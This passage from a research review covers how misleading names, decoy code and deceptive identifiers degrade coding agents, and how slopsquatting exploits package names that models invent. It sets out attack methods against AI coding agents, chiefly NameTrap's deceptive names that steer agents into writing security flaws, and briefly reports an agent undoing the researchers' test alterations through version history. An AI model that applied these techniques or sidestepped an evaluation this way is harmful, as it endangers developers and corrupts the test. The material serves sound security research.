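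Chen and colleagues then ran a control on 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release, which the model could not have seen in training. It solved 17.27% of them both with the original repositories and with all four changes. They conclude that the changes don't make tasks inherently harder and that the earlier losses came from removing familiar cues.

The unchanged pass rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because 17.27% is only 19 of 110 tasks. If GPT-5.4-mini had lost the same fraction of its successes as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have solved 14 or 15, and chance could easily hide a difference of that size. The control also covers only one model.

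The number of actions is more convincing evidence because it doesn't depend on a few successes. It rose by 8% on the new tasks, compared with 76% on SWE-bench Verified, and it rose more in old, widely used repositories than in others. Memorisation therefore probably explains much of the loss on the older benchmark. But the control can't rule out that agents also rely on names in projects they have never seen, where they can't correct misleading names from memory.

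A smaller study suggests that agents cope well when the new names have similar meanings to the old ones. In his master's thesis, *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?*, Drăgoi (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on 25 tasks from two Java projects. He replaced about 900 identifiers in each task with names suggested by a language model. Over ten runs per version, Claude Code's average score rose by 2.6 points and Codex's fell by 0.3, but neither change was statistically significant.

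The names in this study still gave accurate hints, so an agent that trusted them would not be misled. The scoring was also lenient, because it counted the share of all listed tests that passed, including tests that had passed before the repair. Even so, an agent's score on the same task varied between runs, with a typical spread of 3.6 points for Claude Code and 10.6 for Codex. Researchers who run each task only once could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the names.

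Other agent tasks show small losses too. In *AgentXploit* (2026), an agent that looks for security flaws succeeded in 43 of 60 runs on the original code and 41 of 60 after a rewrite that changed names, removed comments and moved files. Zhu and colleagues' rewrites caused a larger drop in a similar task, so the size of the drop may depend on the type of rewrite and the agent.

### Does running more code help?

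SchrodingerRepo offers some support for the idea that running code protects agents from bad names. Of DeepSeek's extra actions, 31% were "probes", short pieces of code that it ran to see how the repository behaved. GPT-5.4-mini used only 4% of its extra actions for probes and mostly read and searched. With all four changes, DeepSeek lost 8% of its original successes and GPT-5.4-mini lost 24%.

This is a correlation between two models that differ in many other ways. On the original code, DeepSeek solved far more tasks and took four times as many actions. Taking many actions is evidently not enough, since Gemini took about as many as DeepSeek and still lost 25% of its successes, although on the tasks with the strongest signs of memorisation. Chen and colleagues don't say how many of Gemini's actions were probes. A better test would vary how much code a single model may run.

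### Small changes and decoy code

In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) made smaller changes but repeated each test many more times. They created 14 kinds of rewrite that preserve a program's behaviour, such as swapping the two branches of a condition or replacing the names of local variables with synonyms. They applied three of the 14, chosen at random, to each altered repository, which typically affected about 7% of its lines.

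They tested four models: Qwen 3.6 27B, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model ran in two scaffolds (the software that supplies a model's tools and manages its work), mini-SWE-agent and the more elaborate OpenCode. The tasks came from two benchmarks, 28 from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from the harder SWE-bench Pro, which made 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. Every agent attempted each task 20 times on the original repository and 20 times on altered versions, with a new alteration for each attempt.

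The average success rate fell in 13 of the 16 configurations, but the drop was statistically significant in only 6. The largest drop was 6.7 percentage points, for Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Pro. Three of the 26 tasks accounted for about two thirds of it. Most repairs were unaffected, but a few became much less reliable.

A model's scaffold could matter as much as the model itself. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen lost 0.2 points in mini-SWE-agent, the smallest loss of the four models, and 5.5 points in OpenCode, the largest. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus did worst of the four in mini-SWE-agent and best in OpenCode. Average losses were smaller in mini-SWE-agent, the simpler scaffold, at 1.3 points versus 1.9 on SWE-bench Verified and 1.9 versus 3.7 on SWE-bench Pro. A model that resists such changes in one company product may therefore not resist them in another.

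Success rates also don't reflect the added expense of successful repairs. On SWE-bench Verified, these repairs became 4% to 23% more expensive in all eight configurations, mainly because the agents processed more text at each step.

Two of the 14 rewrites directly test keyword search by planting decoys. They take a method name or a phrase from the bug report and put it into harmless code that has no effect. For the report about `find_largest`, a decoy in an unrelated class might look like this:

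```python
class ReportPrinter:
    def find_largest(self, *args, **kwargs):
        if False:
            return None
```

Nothing in the program calls this method, and the line under `if False` can never run. But a search for `find_largest` now returns two definitions, and the agent has to work out which one the program uses. It can trace the calls or run the failing example to find out. An agent that trusts the matching name may spend its time on the wrong file.

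Mahmud and colleagues read 20 of the agents' records in detail. In one, Opus searched for a word from the report and was sidetracked by the decoys. In another, MiniMax found the alterations in the project's version history and undid them before starting the repair. Agents did this so often when there were many decoys that the researchers had to limit the number of decoys. An attacker's changes may be harder to undo, because they need not arrive together in the latest update.

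Running tests didn't always help. While Kimi was working on the testing tool pytest, a test failed because Kimi's edit was wrong. Kimi instead blamed a harmless rewrite that had split a piece of text near the relevant code into two parts, and it submitted an incorrect repair. The models in CodeCrash similarly explained away their own correct traces.

Li and colleagues made the decoys more convincing. They renamed the file that needed repair and put a folder with the old name in its place to pass requests on to the real file. They added near-copies of the file nearby, sent imports through a chain of intermediate files, and moved fixed values into separate data files. Together, these changes lowered the average success rate of eight models on SWE-bench Verified from 66.8% to 49.8% and raised the number of files the agents opened from 4.8 to 13.2.

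Misleading file names don't account for all of that loss, because the longer chains and separate data files also create extra work. In a more specific test, Li and colleagues hid the line showing which of the look-alike files the program used, then asked agents to identify them. The eight models answered correctly 28% of the time on average. When two of them were given a summary of how the altered repository was organised, GPT-5 improved from 36% to 61% and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 60% to 85%. The agents could open the right files but often failed to work out how those files were connected.

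### Names chosen to deceive

Neither SchrodingerRepo nor *A Jagged Frontier* used names optimised to deceive. SchrodingerRepo picks its substitutes at random from plausible words, and Mahmud and colleagues chose their alterations without looking at how the agents responded. They describe their results as lower bounds, since an attacker who tested alterations and kept the ones that misled the agents would do more damage.

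In *NameTrap*, Chang, Chen and colleagues tested deceptive names on coding agents in October 2026. They gave the agents public Python files with a piece of code missing and asked them to fill the gap. They changed only the names in the rest of each file, choosing ones that made an insecure solution look like the project's normal practice. The files contained no hidden instructions and no insecure code for the agents to copy.

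When given false names, six agents running Qwen 3.5 27B wrote the targeted security flaw in 31.1% of attempts on average, ranging from 23% for OpenHands to 56% for Aider. The average was 11.8% with random names and 6.6% with neutral names. The content of the false names therefore influenced what the agents wrote, beyond the effect of losing helpful names.

The rate under the original names was zero only because Chang and colleagues had selected files for which ten attempts produced no flaw. Some of those files would probably have produced a flaw in further attempts, so the comparison with neutral names is fairer. They also kept a set of deceptive names only if it had already worked in a trial. An attacker would do the same, but the 31.1% doesn't measure how often untested deceptive names would succeed.

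Across ten models in three of the agents, the average rate was 22.3%. It was 5% to 12% for GPT-5.4-mini and 9% to 40% for Claude Haiku 4.5, though the 40% comes from a single type of flaw. Names prepared with one model often worked on others. Chang and colleagues didn't test the strongest commercial models, which may be harder to influence.

Being able to run code gives the agents limited protection here, because insecure code can work normally and pass ordinary tests. Warning them didn't reliably help either. When Chang and colleagues added a sentence telling the agents to avoid security vulnerabilities, the average rate fell only from 22.3% to 19.2%. It fell in 13 of the 30 combinations of model and agent and rose in 15.

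Seven security scanners found none of the targeted flaws in the renamed files because the flaws were not there yet. Scanning the code the agent writes is more promising. Chang and colleagues counted successful attacks by running two of the same scanners on the finished files, so a developer who ran those scanners before accepting the agent's work would have caught every flaw they counted.

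## Why do models and programmers rely on names?

Relying on names is mostly a good habit. Programmers usually choose names that fit, so a reader who trusts them saves time and is rarely wrong. Language models learn the same habit from their training data. The habit fails when an attacker chooses the names. Even a reader who notices that a name doesn't seem to match the code still has to decide whether the name is false or whether they misread code that was harder than it looked.

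### What a model gains from names

Programmers repeat themselves a lot. *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) reports estimates that code is 8 to 16 times more predictable than English, based on the probabilities that language models give each successive word or symbol. The strict grammar of programming languages explains only part of this. *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (2018) found that Java is more repetitive than English even after allowing for grammar, so much of the repetition must come from how people choose to write. For example, programmers tend to give similar names to code that does similar things.

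A model trained to predict code therefore gains by using names. Suppose a model has to predict the comparison sign in `find_largest`. In this invented example, "greater than" and "less than" are equally likely if the names are neutral, but the real names let the model give "greater than" a probability of 99%. Training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the symbol that came next. In base 2, the penalty is 1 bit for a probability of 50%, 0.01 bits for 99% and 6.6 bits for 1%. If names are accurate 99% of the time, the average penalty for relying on them is 0.08 bits, even counting the 6.6 bits for each false name, compared with 1 bit for ignoring them. If half the names were false, the average penalty for relying on them would be 3.3 bits, and the model would do better to ignore them. Ordinary training data contains few false names, so training on it does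 little to discourage a model from relying on names.

Shen and colleagues connect this reliance on names with research on shortcut learning, in which a model does well on standard tests by using a feature that stops being reliable when conditions change. For example, a model judging whether one sentence follows from another may learn to check whether they share the same words. That often works, but it fails for "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog", which share all their words even though neither follows from the other. Researchers usually expose a shortcut by building cases where relying on the feature gives the wrong answer, as Face/Off does with names.

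Names may also help a model recall code it has seen before, as the results on memorised repositories suggested. In a preliminary test for *When Names Disappear*, Le and colleagues removed the names from ClassEval programs, and accuracy at predicting the programs' outputs fell from 85.7% to 76.1%. They suggest that names act as cues for retrieving memorised patterns.

The same statistics can help find bugs. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015) studied ten Java projects and found that buggy code tends to be less predictable to a language model than other code. Inspecting the least predictable lines was about as efficient as using some well-known bug-finding tools. But an attacker can choose false names that look ordinary, so predictability is poor evidence that code is safe.

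### When the code seems to contradict the name

If a function's name conflicts with what a reader has worked out the function does, the name may be false or the reader may have made a mistake. Which is more likely depends on how often each happens.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 99% of function names are accurate and that a reader, human or model, judges correctly 90% of the time whether a function does what its name suggests. Out of 1,000 functions, 990 have accurate names. The reader misjudges 99 of these and sees a contradiction that isn't there. The other 10 have false names, and the reader catches 9. That makes 108 apparent contradictions, of which only 9, or about 8%, involve a false name.

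In general, if names are accurate with probability *n* and readings are correct with probability *r*, the chance that a contradicted name is false is

(1 − *n*)*r* / [(1 − *n*)*r* + *n*(1 − *r*)].

The name is more likely to be false than true only when the reading is more reliable than names are, that is, when *r* is greater than *n*.

| Invented situation | Accurate names | Correct readings | Chance that a contradicted name is false |
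|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | 99% | 90% | 8% |
| An attacker has made half the names false | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary code, with a check that errs once in a thousand | 99% | 99.9% | 91% |

When a name conflicts with other evidence about what code does, trusting the name is usually right in ordinary code but usually wrong in an attack. The reader may be unable to tell which case applies. A more reliable check helps because the reader can trust its result in both cases.

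Even 8% can justify a second look at a function that handles passwords. It is eight times the original 1%, and checking takes little effort compared with the harm a missed backdoor could do.

The calculation also overestimates the reader's accuracy, because it assumes that a false name doesn't make misreading more likely, and the experiments on misleading names show that it does. If the reader caught only 5 of the 10 false names, the chance that a contradicted name is false would drop to about 5%, and the reader wouldn't suspect the other five.

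A measured figure to replace the invented 99% is hard to find. Researchers have catalogued "linguistic antipatterns", recurring mismatches between names and code, such as a function whose name starts with `is` but that doesn't return true or false. A catalogue doesn't measure how common these mismatches are. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, write that comments, names and code typically agree in well-maintained projects but often diverge in practice, but they give no figure for how often.

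The closest thing to an estimate of how often names mislead comes from a small experiment. In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, Avidan and Feitelson (2017) asked nine professional developers to work out what six methods (functions that belong to a class) did. The methods came from production code and had either their original variable names or single letters. For three of the six, the original names made no significant difference, which Avidan and Feitelson blame on names that were poor or even misleading. Half is an alarming share, but six methods can't represent software in general, and a study of nine people could easily miss a real benefit. A name can also be useless without being false, so the three methods didn't necessarily all have misleading names.

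### How programmers cope with false names

Programmers look for "beacons", familiar features that help them guess what code is for before reading all of it. Examples include a name like `find_largest` and a typical loop. Shen and colleagues cite earlier research in which misleading beacons gave programmers a false first impression.

Accurate names help programmers understand code. In *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension*, 88 Java developers found logic errors in short pieces of code about 14% faster when the names were descriptive than when they were shorter and vaguer. The advantage disappeared for syntax errors, which a reader can find without understanding the code. Only the more experienced developers showed the advantage, so experience seems to teach people to use names more, at least when the names are good.

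Experiments with false names are rarer. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) gave 50 computer science undergraduates 75 minutes to predict the outputs of 12 short functions each, without running them. The study's 20 functions, half in Python and half in JavaScript, came in five versions. One kept the original variable names, one had neutral names, and one had misleading names from unrelated code. A fourth disguised the order of the steps, and the fifth combined this with renaming.

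In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le and colleagues gave the same functions to seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of predictions that the students and the two best models got right.

| Version | All students | Students with over a year's experience | DeepSeek-Qwen 7B | SmolLM3 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original variable names | 40.5 | 40.5 | 63.8 | 45.0 |
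| Neutral names | 38.7 | 44.0 | 64.2 | 44.0 |
| Misleading names | 38.0 | 55.6 | 51.8 | 34.2 |
| Steps disguised | 34.2 | 40.0 | 57.0 | 37.6 |
| Steps disguised and names changed | 31.1 | 37.5 | 56.2 | 33.0 |

The students had most trouble when the order of the steps was disguised, while DeepSeek-Qwen had most trouble with misleading names. The most experienced students even did better with misleading names. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that an obvious mismatch makes experienced readers suspicious early, so they trace the code instead of guessing.

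The students' response times offer some support for this. In most versions, correct answers tended to be quicker than wrong ones, presumably because students who understood the code didn't need long, but with misleading names, correct answers were slower. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to the Stroop effect, in which people take longer to name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in blue. A student who answers quickly may be relying on the name, while one who takes longer has time to override it. But nobody assigned students to answer quickly or slowly, so other differences between them could explain the pattern.

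The human results are too uncertain to support a firm contrast with the models. The students' scores for neutral and misleading names are based on only 106 and 121 answers, so a true difference of 10 points in either direction would not be surprising. Le and colleagues use "experts" to mean students who reported more than a year's experience with the language. The experts' scores of 55.6% and 44.0% are consistent with just 15 correct answers out of 27 and 11 out of 25.

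The baseline is also weaker than it looks, because Nguyen and colleagues replaced the function's own name with a placeholder in every version except the misleading one. Even the "original" code therefore lacked what is often its most informative name. That may be why Python students scored only 37.5% with the original variable names but 52.5% with neutral ones, though chance could also explain the difference. In JavaScript, scores were higher with the original names (43.3%) than with neutral ones (21.3%).

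The model scores also have problems. Each one averages 500 attempts, but on only 20 functions and with 21 different prompts, some of which discouraged reasoning or allowed very little of it. Most of DeepSeek-Qwen's drop came from JavaScript, where its score fell from 58% to 38%, while in Python it fell from 70% to 65%. The other five models did so badly on every version that their scores are weak evidence about the effect of names. For example, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 23.4% to 12.4%, while DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B scored 13.4% both times.

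The four reasoning models tended to fail on the same tasks as the students, with rank correlations of 0.30 to 0.47, where 1 would mean an identical order of difficulty. The correlation was close to zero for the other three models. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) recorded programmers' brain activity and eye movements, and found that code constructs that produced a distinctive brain response also tended to surprise language models. However, that study concerned confusing constructs, and a well-chosen false name may not confuse anyone.

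A model's confidence also does not reveal that a name has misled it. In a separate test on 50 problems, Le and colleagues compared models' confidence in their wrong answers under neutral and misleading names. Average confidence was lower with misleading names on 26 problems and higher on 24.

### How a false name affects a model's calculations

Behavioural tests show that names change a model's answers, but not how. Some researchers investigate this by examining or altering the numbers that a model computes as it processes text. A model has a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. This list is the model's internal state at that layer and token.

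Abdelsalam and colleagues wrote 45 short Python functions, each in three versions. In the first, the name or comment matched the code. In the second, they changed a word in the name or comment, such as "even" to "odd". In the third, they kept the original words but changed the code so that it no longer matched. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the CodeLlama, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families.

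The conflicts reduced correct output predictions by 39.7 percentage points on average. Many wrong answers were exactly what the false name or comment implied. The models made the same kind of error when they wrote tests for the functions, so some tests would have failed correct code or passed code that didn't do what the tests appeared to check. The drop is inflated because Abdelsalam and colleagues kept only functions that misled at least one of the four models.

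They then used activation patching to trace the conflict through each model. They ran the model on two versions of a function, copied the internal state for one token at one layer from the first run into the second, and checked whether the second run's answer moved toward the first's. A score of 1 means the copied state shifted the model's preference completely.

Around layer 2, the changed word had the strongest effect, with a typical score of 1.01. Around layers 10 and 11, a few later tokens had gained some of this influence, with a typical score of 0.52. By layers 23 to 26, near the end of the model, the influence had reached the last token before the answer, with a score of 1.00.

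In one example, the code tested whether a number was even by checking for a remainder of 0, but the text included the word "odd". Halfway through the model, the internal state for the `0` affected the answer in a way that could only have come from the word "odd", because the `0` was the same in both versions. By then, the model no longer represented the code and the misleading word separately. This may partly explain why telling a model to ignore names works so poorly, though the study didn't test such instructions.

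Patching shows where the information is, but it doesn't identify the components that move it there. The three stages also appeared when the researchers changed the code instead of the words, so they probably describe how a model handles any important detail. They don't explain why the model so often follows the false word.

### Can researchers restore the right answer?

In *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, Lucchetti and Guha (2024) tried to reverse the effect of renaming. They tested the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of StarCoderBase on predicting a variable's type. They started with programs for which a model predicted the right type, then changed names or removed other type annotations until it predicted a wrong one. In one case, renaming the parameter `config` to `__tmp0` was enough to make the smaller model predict an invented type,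 `Repository`, instead of the correct type, `dict`.

For each layer, they subtracted the model's internal state on the altered program from its state on the original, and averaged the differences over many programs. They then added this average, called a "steering vector", to the model's state while it worked on altered programs it hadn't seen before. If renaming had destroyed the information the model needed, a general correction like this shouldn't help.

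Steering helped a great deal when the altered names were type names, such as a class called `Point`. In the smaller model, it repaired 90% of these errors in Python, while a random vector repaired 10%. Vectors made from Python programs also worked on TypeScript, and vice versa. Lucchetti and Guha conclude that the models have a general method for inferring types and that unusual names can stop them from using it.

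The evidence is much weaker for variable names. In the smaller model, steering repaired only 24% of the errors caused by renaming variables, while a random vector repaired 17%. In the larger model, the rates were 20% and 11%. The new names were arbitrary, so the study doesn't show whether steering can counteract a name that suggests something false. In Face/Off's type-inference control, misleading names barely affected larger models.

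A third approach tests whether a model's internal state records what a variable does. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* uses a classification of variables by role. In `find_largest`, for example, `largest` is a "most-wanted holder" because it keeps the best value seen so far. The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to recognise 11 such roles from the internal states of five models with 2 to 12 billion parameters.

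The probes worked well and hardly needed the variable's name. Given one variable with a role and one without it, they ranked the right one higher about 88% of the time after neutral renaming, at most 1.7 percentage points lower than before. So these models represent something about a variable's behaviour, although the other names and comments remained in the code and may have helped. When the researchers edited the code to remove a role, the probes usually gave the edited version a lower score but still classified about 70% of the edited variables as having the old role.

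The models may not use this information even though they have it. When the researchers tried to add or remove roles by changing the models' internal states, the changes often broke the generated code. They were not clearly more likely than random changes to alter the role and still produce code that passed the tests.

It therefore remains unclear whether a misleading name prevents a model from working out what the code does, or whether the model works it out but gives the name more weight. Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to do the latter when it wrote correct descriptions beside false names. The patching results suggest that a false word can affect how a small model represents the code long before it answers. To investigate, researchers could use the role probes on code with misleading names and compare the results with the model's answers, but the published study tested only neutral renaming.

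## How do code models lead developers to false package names?

Code models mostly lead developers to false package names by inventing plausible ones. In the most careful recent measurement, five models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named. Trying to install an invented package fails if nobody has registered the name, but becomes dangerous once an attacker has. Models also sometimes name a real package that isn't the one the developer needs, and checking that the package exists won't catch that mistake.

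### What a registry can confirm

Running `pip install` with a package name installs whatever someone has published on PyPI under that name. Pip normally picks the newest suitable version and also installs its dependencies.

Pip does not check whether a package is the one the developer intended. Neither PyPI nor npm reviews first-time uploads, as Churilov (2026) notes in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*. A successful lookup therefore shows only that someone has registered the name.

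Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, gives a harmless example. A Python programmer who wants to extract tables from PDF files needs the package `tabula-py`, but a model may recommend `tabula`, a real package that formats tables as plain text, has nothing to do with PDF files, and had its last release in November 2012.

### Typing errors, private names and invented names

Typosquatting exploits typing errors. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) cites a study by Tschacher that counted 45,334 installations of typosquatted packages in two weeks across the Python, JavaScript and Ruby registries. People also misremember names. Programmers load the machine-learning library scikit-learn as `sklearn`, and many try to install it under that name. PyPI has an `sklearn` package meant to direct them to `scikit-learn`, and it had about 1.8 million downloads in 30 days in mid-2026.

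Dependency confusion works even if the developer types the right name. Many companies keep internal packages on a private registry. If pip searches both that registry and PyPI, it treats packages with the same name as versions of one package and picks the highest version number. An outsider who learns an internal name can publish a public package with a higher version number, and pip will choose it. Alex Birsan disclosed the problem in 2021, after using it to get code into Apple, Microsoft and other companies. In a later attack, someone uploaded a package to PyPI under the name of a dependency of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and the package stole login keys from people who ran the standard PyTorch installation.

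In slopsquatting, an attacker asks models many programming questions, collects the nonexistent package names in their answers, and registers some of them. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the word in April 2025 from "AI slop" and "typosquatting", according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026). The developer doesn't have to mistype anything, and the attacker doesn't need to know any company's internal names. Churilov's search for invented names cost about $1,160 in model fees, and registering a name is free.

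### How often models invent packages

The usual baseline is *We Have a Package for You!*, which Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues presented at USENIX Security 2025. They collected 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples from 16 models released between mid-2023 and mid-2024. According to Churilov's summary, commercial models invented an average of 5.2% of the packages they recommended, and open models invented 21.7%. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names.

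The combined figure of 19.7% is still repeated, for example in the title of a company blog post, Churchill's *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (2026). It is a poor guide to current models because most of the recommendations came from open models, which pulled the average close to their rate, and those models are now more than two years old.

Churilov gave the same questions to five newer models in April 2026. About half of the questions came from the programming site Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest. Equal numbers were about Python and JavaScript. The models produced 199,840 answers, which mentioned packages in installation commands and import statements. The table shows the percentage of those mentions that used an invented name, and the percentage of answers with at least one invented name.

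| Model | All mentions | Python mentions | JavaScript mentions | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63 | 4.38 | 2.04 | 2.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09 | 5.13 | 1.67 | 2.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77 | 5.64 | 2.74 | 3.39 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80 | 5.51 | 2.93 | 2.66 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02 | 5.95 | 2.67 | 2.15 |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention but the lowest per answer, mainly because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the questions. The differences in the rate per mention between Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-5.4-mini could be due to chance.

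DeepSeek, the only open model of the five, did about as well as the commercial ones, so the large gap between open and commercial models in 2024 has closed among leading models. Smaller open models may still invent names as often as before. The commercial models have improved little, if at all. The lowest rate of invented names in 2024 was GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59%, almost the same as Haiku's.

The rate of invented packages depends heavily on the question. The models invented 2.3% to 3.1% of packages when answering the two sets of Stack Overflow questions and 4.8% to 5.4% when answering the two sets written by a language model. Hillah and colleagues found an even larger contrast when they tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the small, old CodeLlama 7B. They first used 189 realistic tasks that mostly called for mainstream libraries, and none of the 1,134 answers imported an invented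 package. When they used 100 prompts that asked for obscure or made-up libraries, 244 of the 600 answers did. Many of those prompts included the false name, so the second result is a poor guide to ordinary use.

None of these experiments tested agents that can search the web or look up a package before recommending it. Churilov notes that such searches could eliminate invented names, so his rates may not apply to agents.

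### Why the corrected rates are lower

Churilov's figures come from the November 2026 version of his paper, which replaces all earlier versions. He previously compared the models' answers with lists of package names saved in 2025. For the new version, he checked the live registries, using two separate data sources for each. He counted a name as absent only if it was missing from both sources in two rounds of checks at least 12 hours apart.

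He also compared each package's creation date with the date of the model's answer, so a name still counted as invented if someone created the package after the model named it.

These corrections lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. For Claude Haiku 4.5, they removed 296 of the 1,394 invented mentions, leaving 1,098. Of those removed, 189 were correct import statements for real packages that, like Pillow, are installed under a different name. Another 51 were packages that already existed, and 44 were names that no registry would accept. The other 12 were one spelling variant and 11 names whose status he couldn't establish.

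Churilov didn't apply the same corrections to the 2024 results. The comparison may therefore flatter the newer models.

### Names that every model invents

The five models invented 2,282 different package names between them. All five invented 104 of these, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These shared names are fewer than 5% of the total but account for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented names, or 42%. An attacker who registered a few of them could reach users of several companies' models.

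More than half of the 104 names differ by a single character from the name of a registered package. Churilov suggests that the models may have learned some of the others from tutorials that use a library's informal name. Models may also extend a real naming convention too far. Four of the npm names begin with `@ember/`, a prefix that belongs to the makers of the web framework Ember. Ember's code uses such names for internal modules that developers cannot install as separate packages.

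Outsiders can't register some of the invented names. Only Ember's makers can publish under their prefix, and PyPI refuses names that are on a prohibited list or too similar to existing ones. The security company Socket judged that an outsider could register the other 12 npm names. Churilov doesn't have a current figure for how many of the 88 PyPI names an outsider could register.

### Does anyone register the invented names?

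Churilov's list of shared names became public by accident on 30 April 2026, one day after he disclosed it privately to PyPI and Socket. It stayed online until November. He used the mistake to test whether publishing invented names leads people to register them.

One comparison used 87 published names and 101 unpublished ones of similar length and frequency that four of the five models had invented. None of the published names had been registered, while 2 of the unpublished ones had. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of publication on the registration rate runs from a decrease of 6.9 percentage points to an increase of 2.5 points.

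This is weak evidence that publishing such a list is safe. Only 20 people or programs had downloaded the archived copy, so few attackers may have seen it.

Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or 1.1%. At least one of the new packages carried malware, and npm removed it. Two others were empty. The publisher of one described it as a reservation, and the other had the only newly registered name from the published list. Churilov didn't inspect the remaining 22, so the share of names used for attacks could be much lower than 1.1%.

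The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the experiment. The registries had removed the malware, and npm had blocked reuse of 13 of the names by putting its own placeholder on them. The attackers may have chosen plausible names to fool people, and a model that produces plausible names would sometimes choose the same ones, so the overlap doesn't prove that the attackers had studied language models.

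### Why checking that a package exists isn't enough

Looking up every recommended package before installing it doesn't protect developers once an attacker has registered a false name, because the lookup will find a package. It only catches names that nobody has registered, which are harmless for now.

In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) measured how many suspicious names a lookup would miss. They gave 300 Python requests to Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a developer's own computer, and passed most of its failures to the larger Llama 3.3 70B. Many of the requests were designed to provoke invented names. Their detector looked up each name on PyPI and, if the package existed, used a classifier to check whether its name and registry record looked suspicious.

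The detector flagged 179 of 823 package mentions. About half of the flagged names existed on PyPI, so a simple lookup would not have flagged them.

Raj and Sahu describe these existing packages as squats or low-quality lookalikes, but they didn't check whether any were malicious, and some of the recommendations were probably harmless. Of the 90 flags on existing packages, 36 were for `pil`. A program that loads Pillow with `import PIL` is correct, even though someone else holds that name on PyPI. Similarly, `skimage`, another flagged name, is the name programs use to import scikit-image. The study therefore shows that the wrong package can pass a lookup, but not that half of the false names lead to harmful packages.

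A package's registry record can help identify false recommendations. Hillah and colleagues' detector looks for packages that are new and have only one release, an empty author field or almost no description. It flagged two packages that had passed a lookup, and gave each a 30% chance of being a false recommendation. Hillah and colleagues left open whether either was malicious, because a legitimate new project can look the same.

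Raj and Sahu's classifier relied mostly on whether a package listed any maintainers and linked to the code-hosting site GitHub. An attacker can fill in an author's name and add a repository link, but Raj and Sahu didn't test the classifier against attackers who do this. Asking a second model didn't help much. The larger Llama model produced clean code for only 14 of the 85 requests that the smaller one had failed, and it often invented the same names.

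### Restricting a model to names on a list

A stricter defence prevents a model from writing an unknown package name. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that monitors the model's output and intervenes when it writes an installation command. A language model writes one token at a time, choosing from a set of possible next tokens. The program removes every token that couldn't lead to a name on its list of known packages, and lets the model end the name only when it matches a full name on that list.

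For example, after writing `pip install tabula`, the model may stop, because `tabula` is on PyPI's list, or continue to `tabula-py`. It can't add an ending that would produce an unlisted name.

Liu and colleagues tested PackMonitor on five models from 2023 and 2024, using a list of 706,618 PyPI packages. They compared it with retrieval, which adds information about real packages to the prompt, and with self-checking, in which the model reviews its own answer. The table gives the percentage of recommended packages that were invented.

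| Model | No defence | Retrieval | Self-checking | Both | PackMonitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 8.39 | 5.77 | 7.55 | 6.17 | 0 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 6.27 | 5.94 | 3.98 | 1.30 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 3.25 | 3.33 | 1.95 | 2.54 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.93 | 4.79 | 3.93 | 4.34 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.71 | 5.15 | 4.22 | 4.76 | 0 |

PackMonitor made answers take about 0.06 to 0.6 seconds longer, an increase of 7% to 28%. It didn't change the models' scores on HumanEval, a standard programming test, because it intervenes only in installation commands. Retraining, tested on a different set of questions, lowered DeepSeek-Coder's rate of invented names from 16.1% to 2.7%, but it also lowered the model's Pass@1 on HumanEval from 72.6% to 45.7%.

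The zeros follow from PackMonitor's design, which allows only names on the list that defines which names are real. Liu and colleagues didn't measure whether the model chose the package the task needed. When a model would otherwise invent a name, PackMonitor forces it to write an existing one, which may belong to an unrelated project or to an attacker. The installation would then succeed with the wrong package instead of failing.

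The choice of list matters because a list of everything on PyPI includes any malicious package that PyPI's maintainers haven't yet found. Liu and colleagues' method, PackMonitor, also accepts a custom list, so a company could restrict a model to packages that its staff have approved. That would exclude newly registered malicious packages, though an approved package can still hide harmful code. The tests covered only `pip install` commands in chat answers, not agents or files that list a project's dependencies. PackMonitor also requires control over how the model selects tokens, which customers of closed commercial models usually don't have.

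Other tools work outside the model. *YUL* (2026) describes install-time guards that block packages already listed in a malware database but can't detect new attacks. *YUL* itself checks the dependency file when an agent writes it, before installation starts, but its main purpose is to stop agents from choosing outdated versions.

### Do agents notice lookalike packages?

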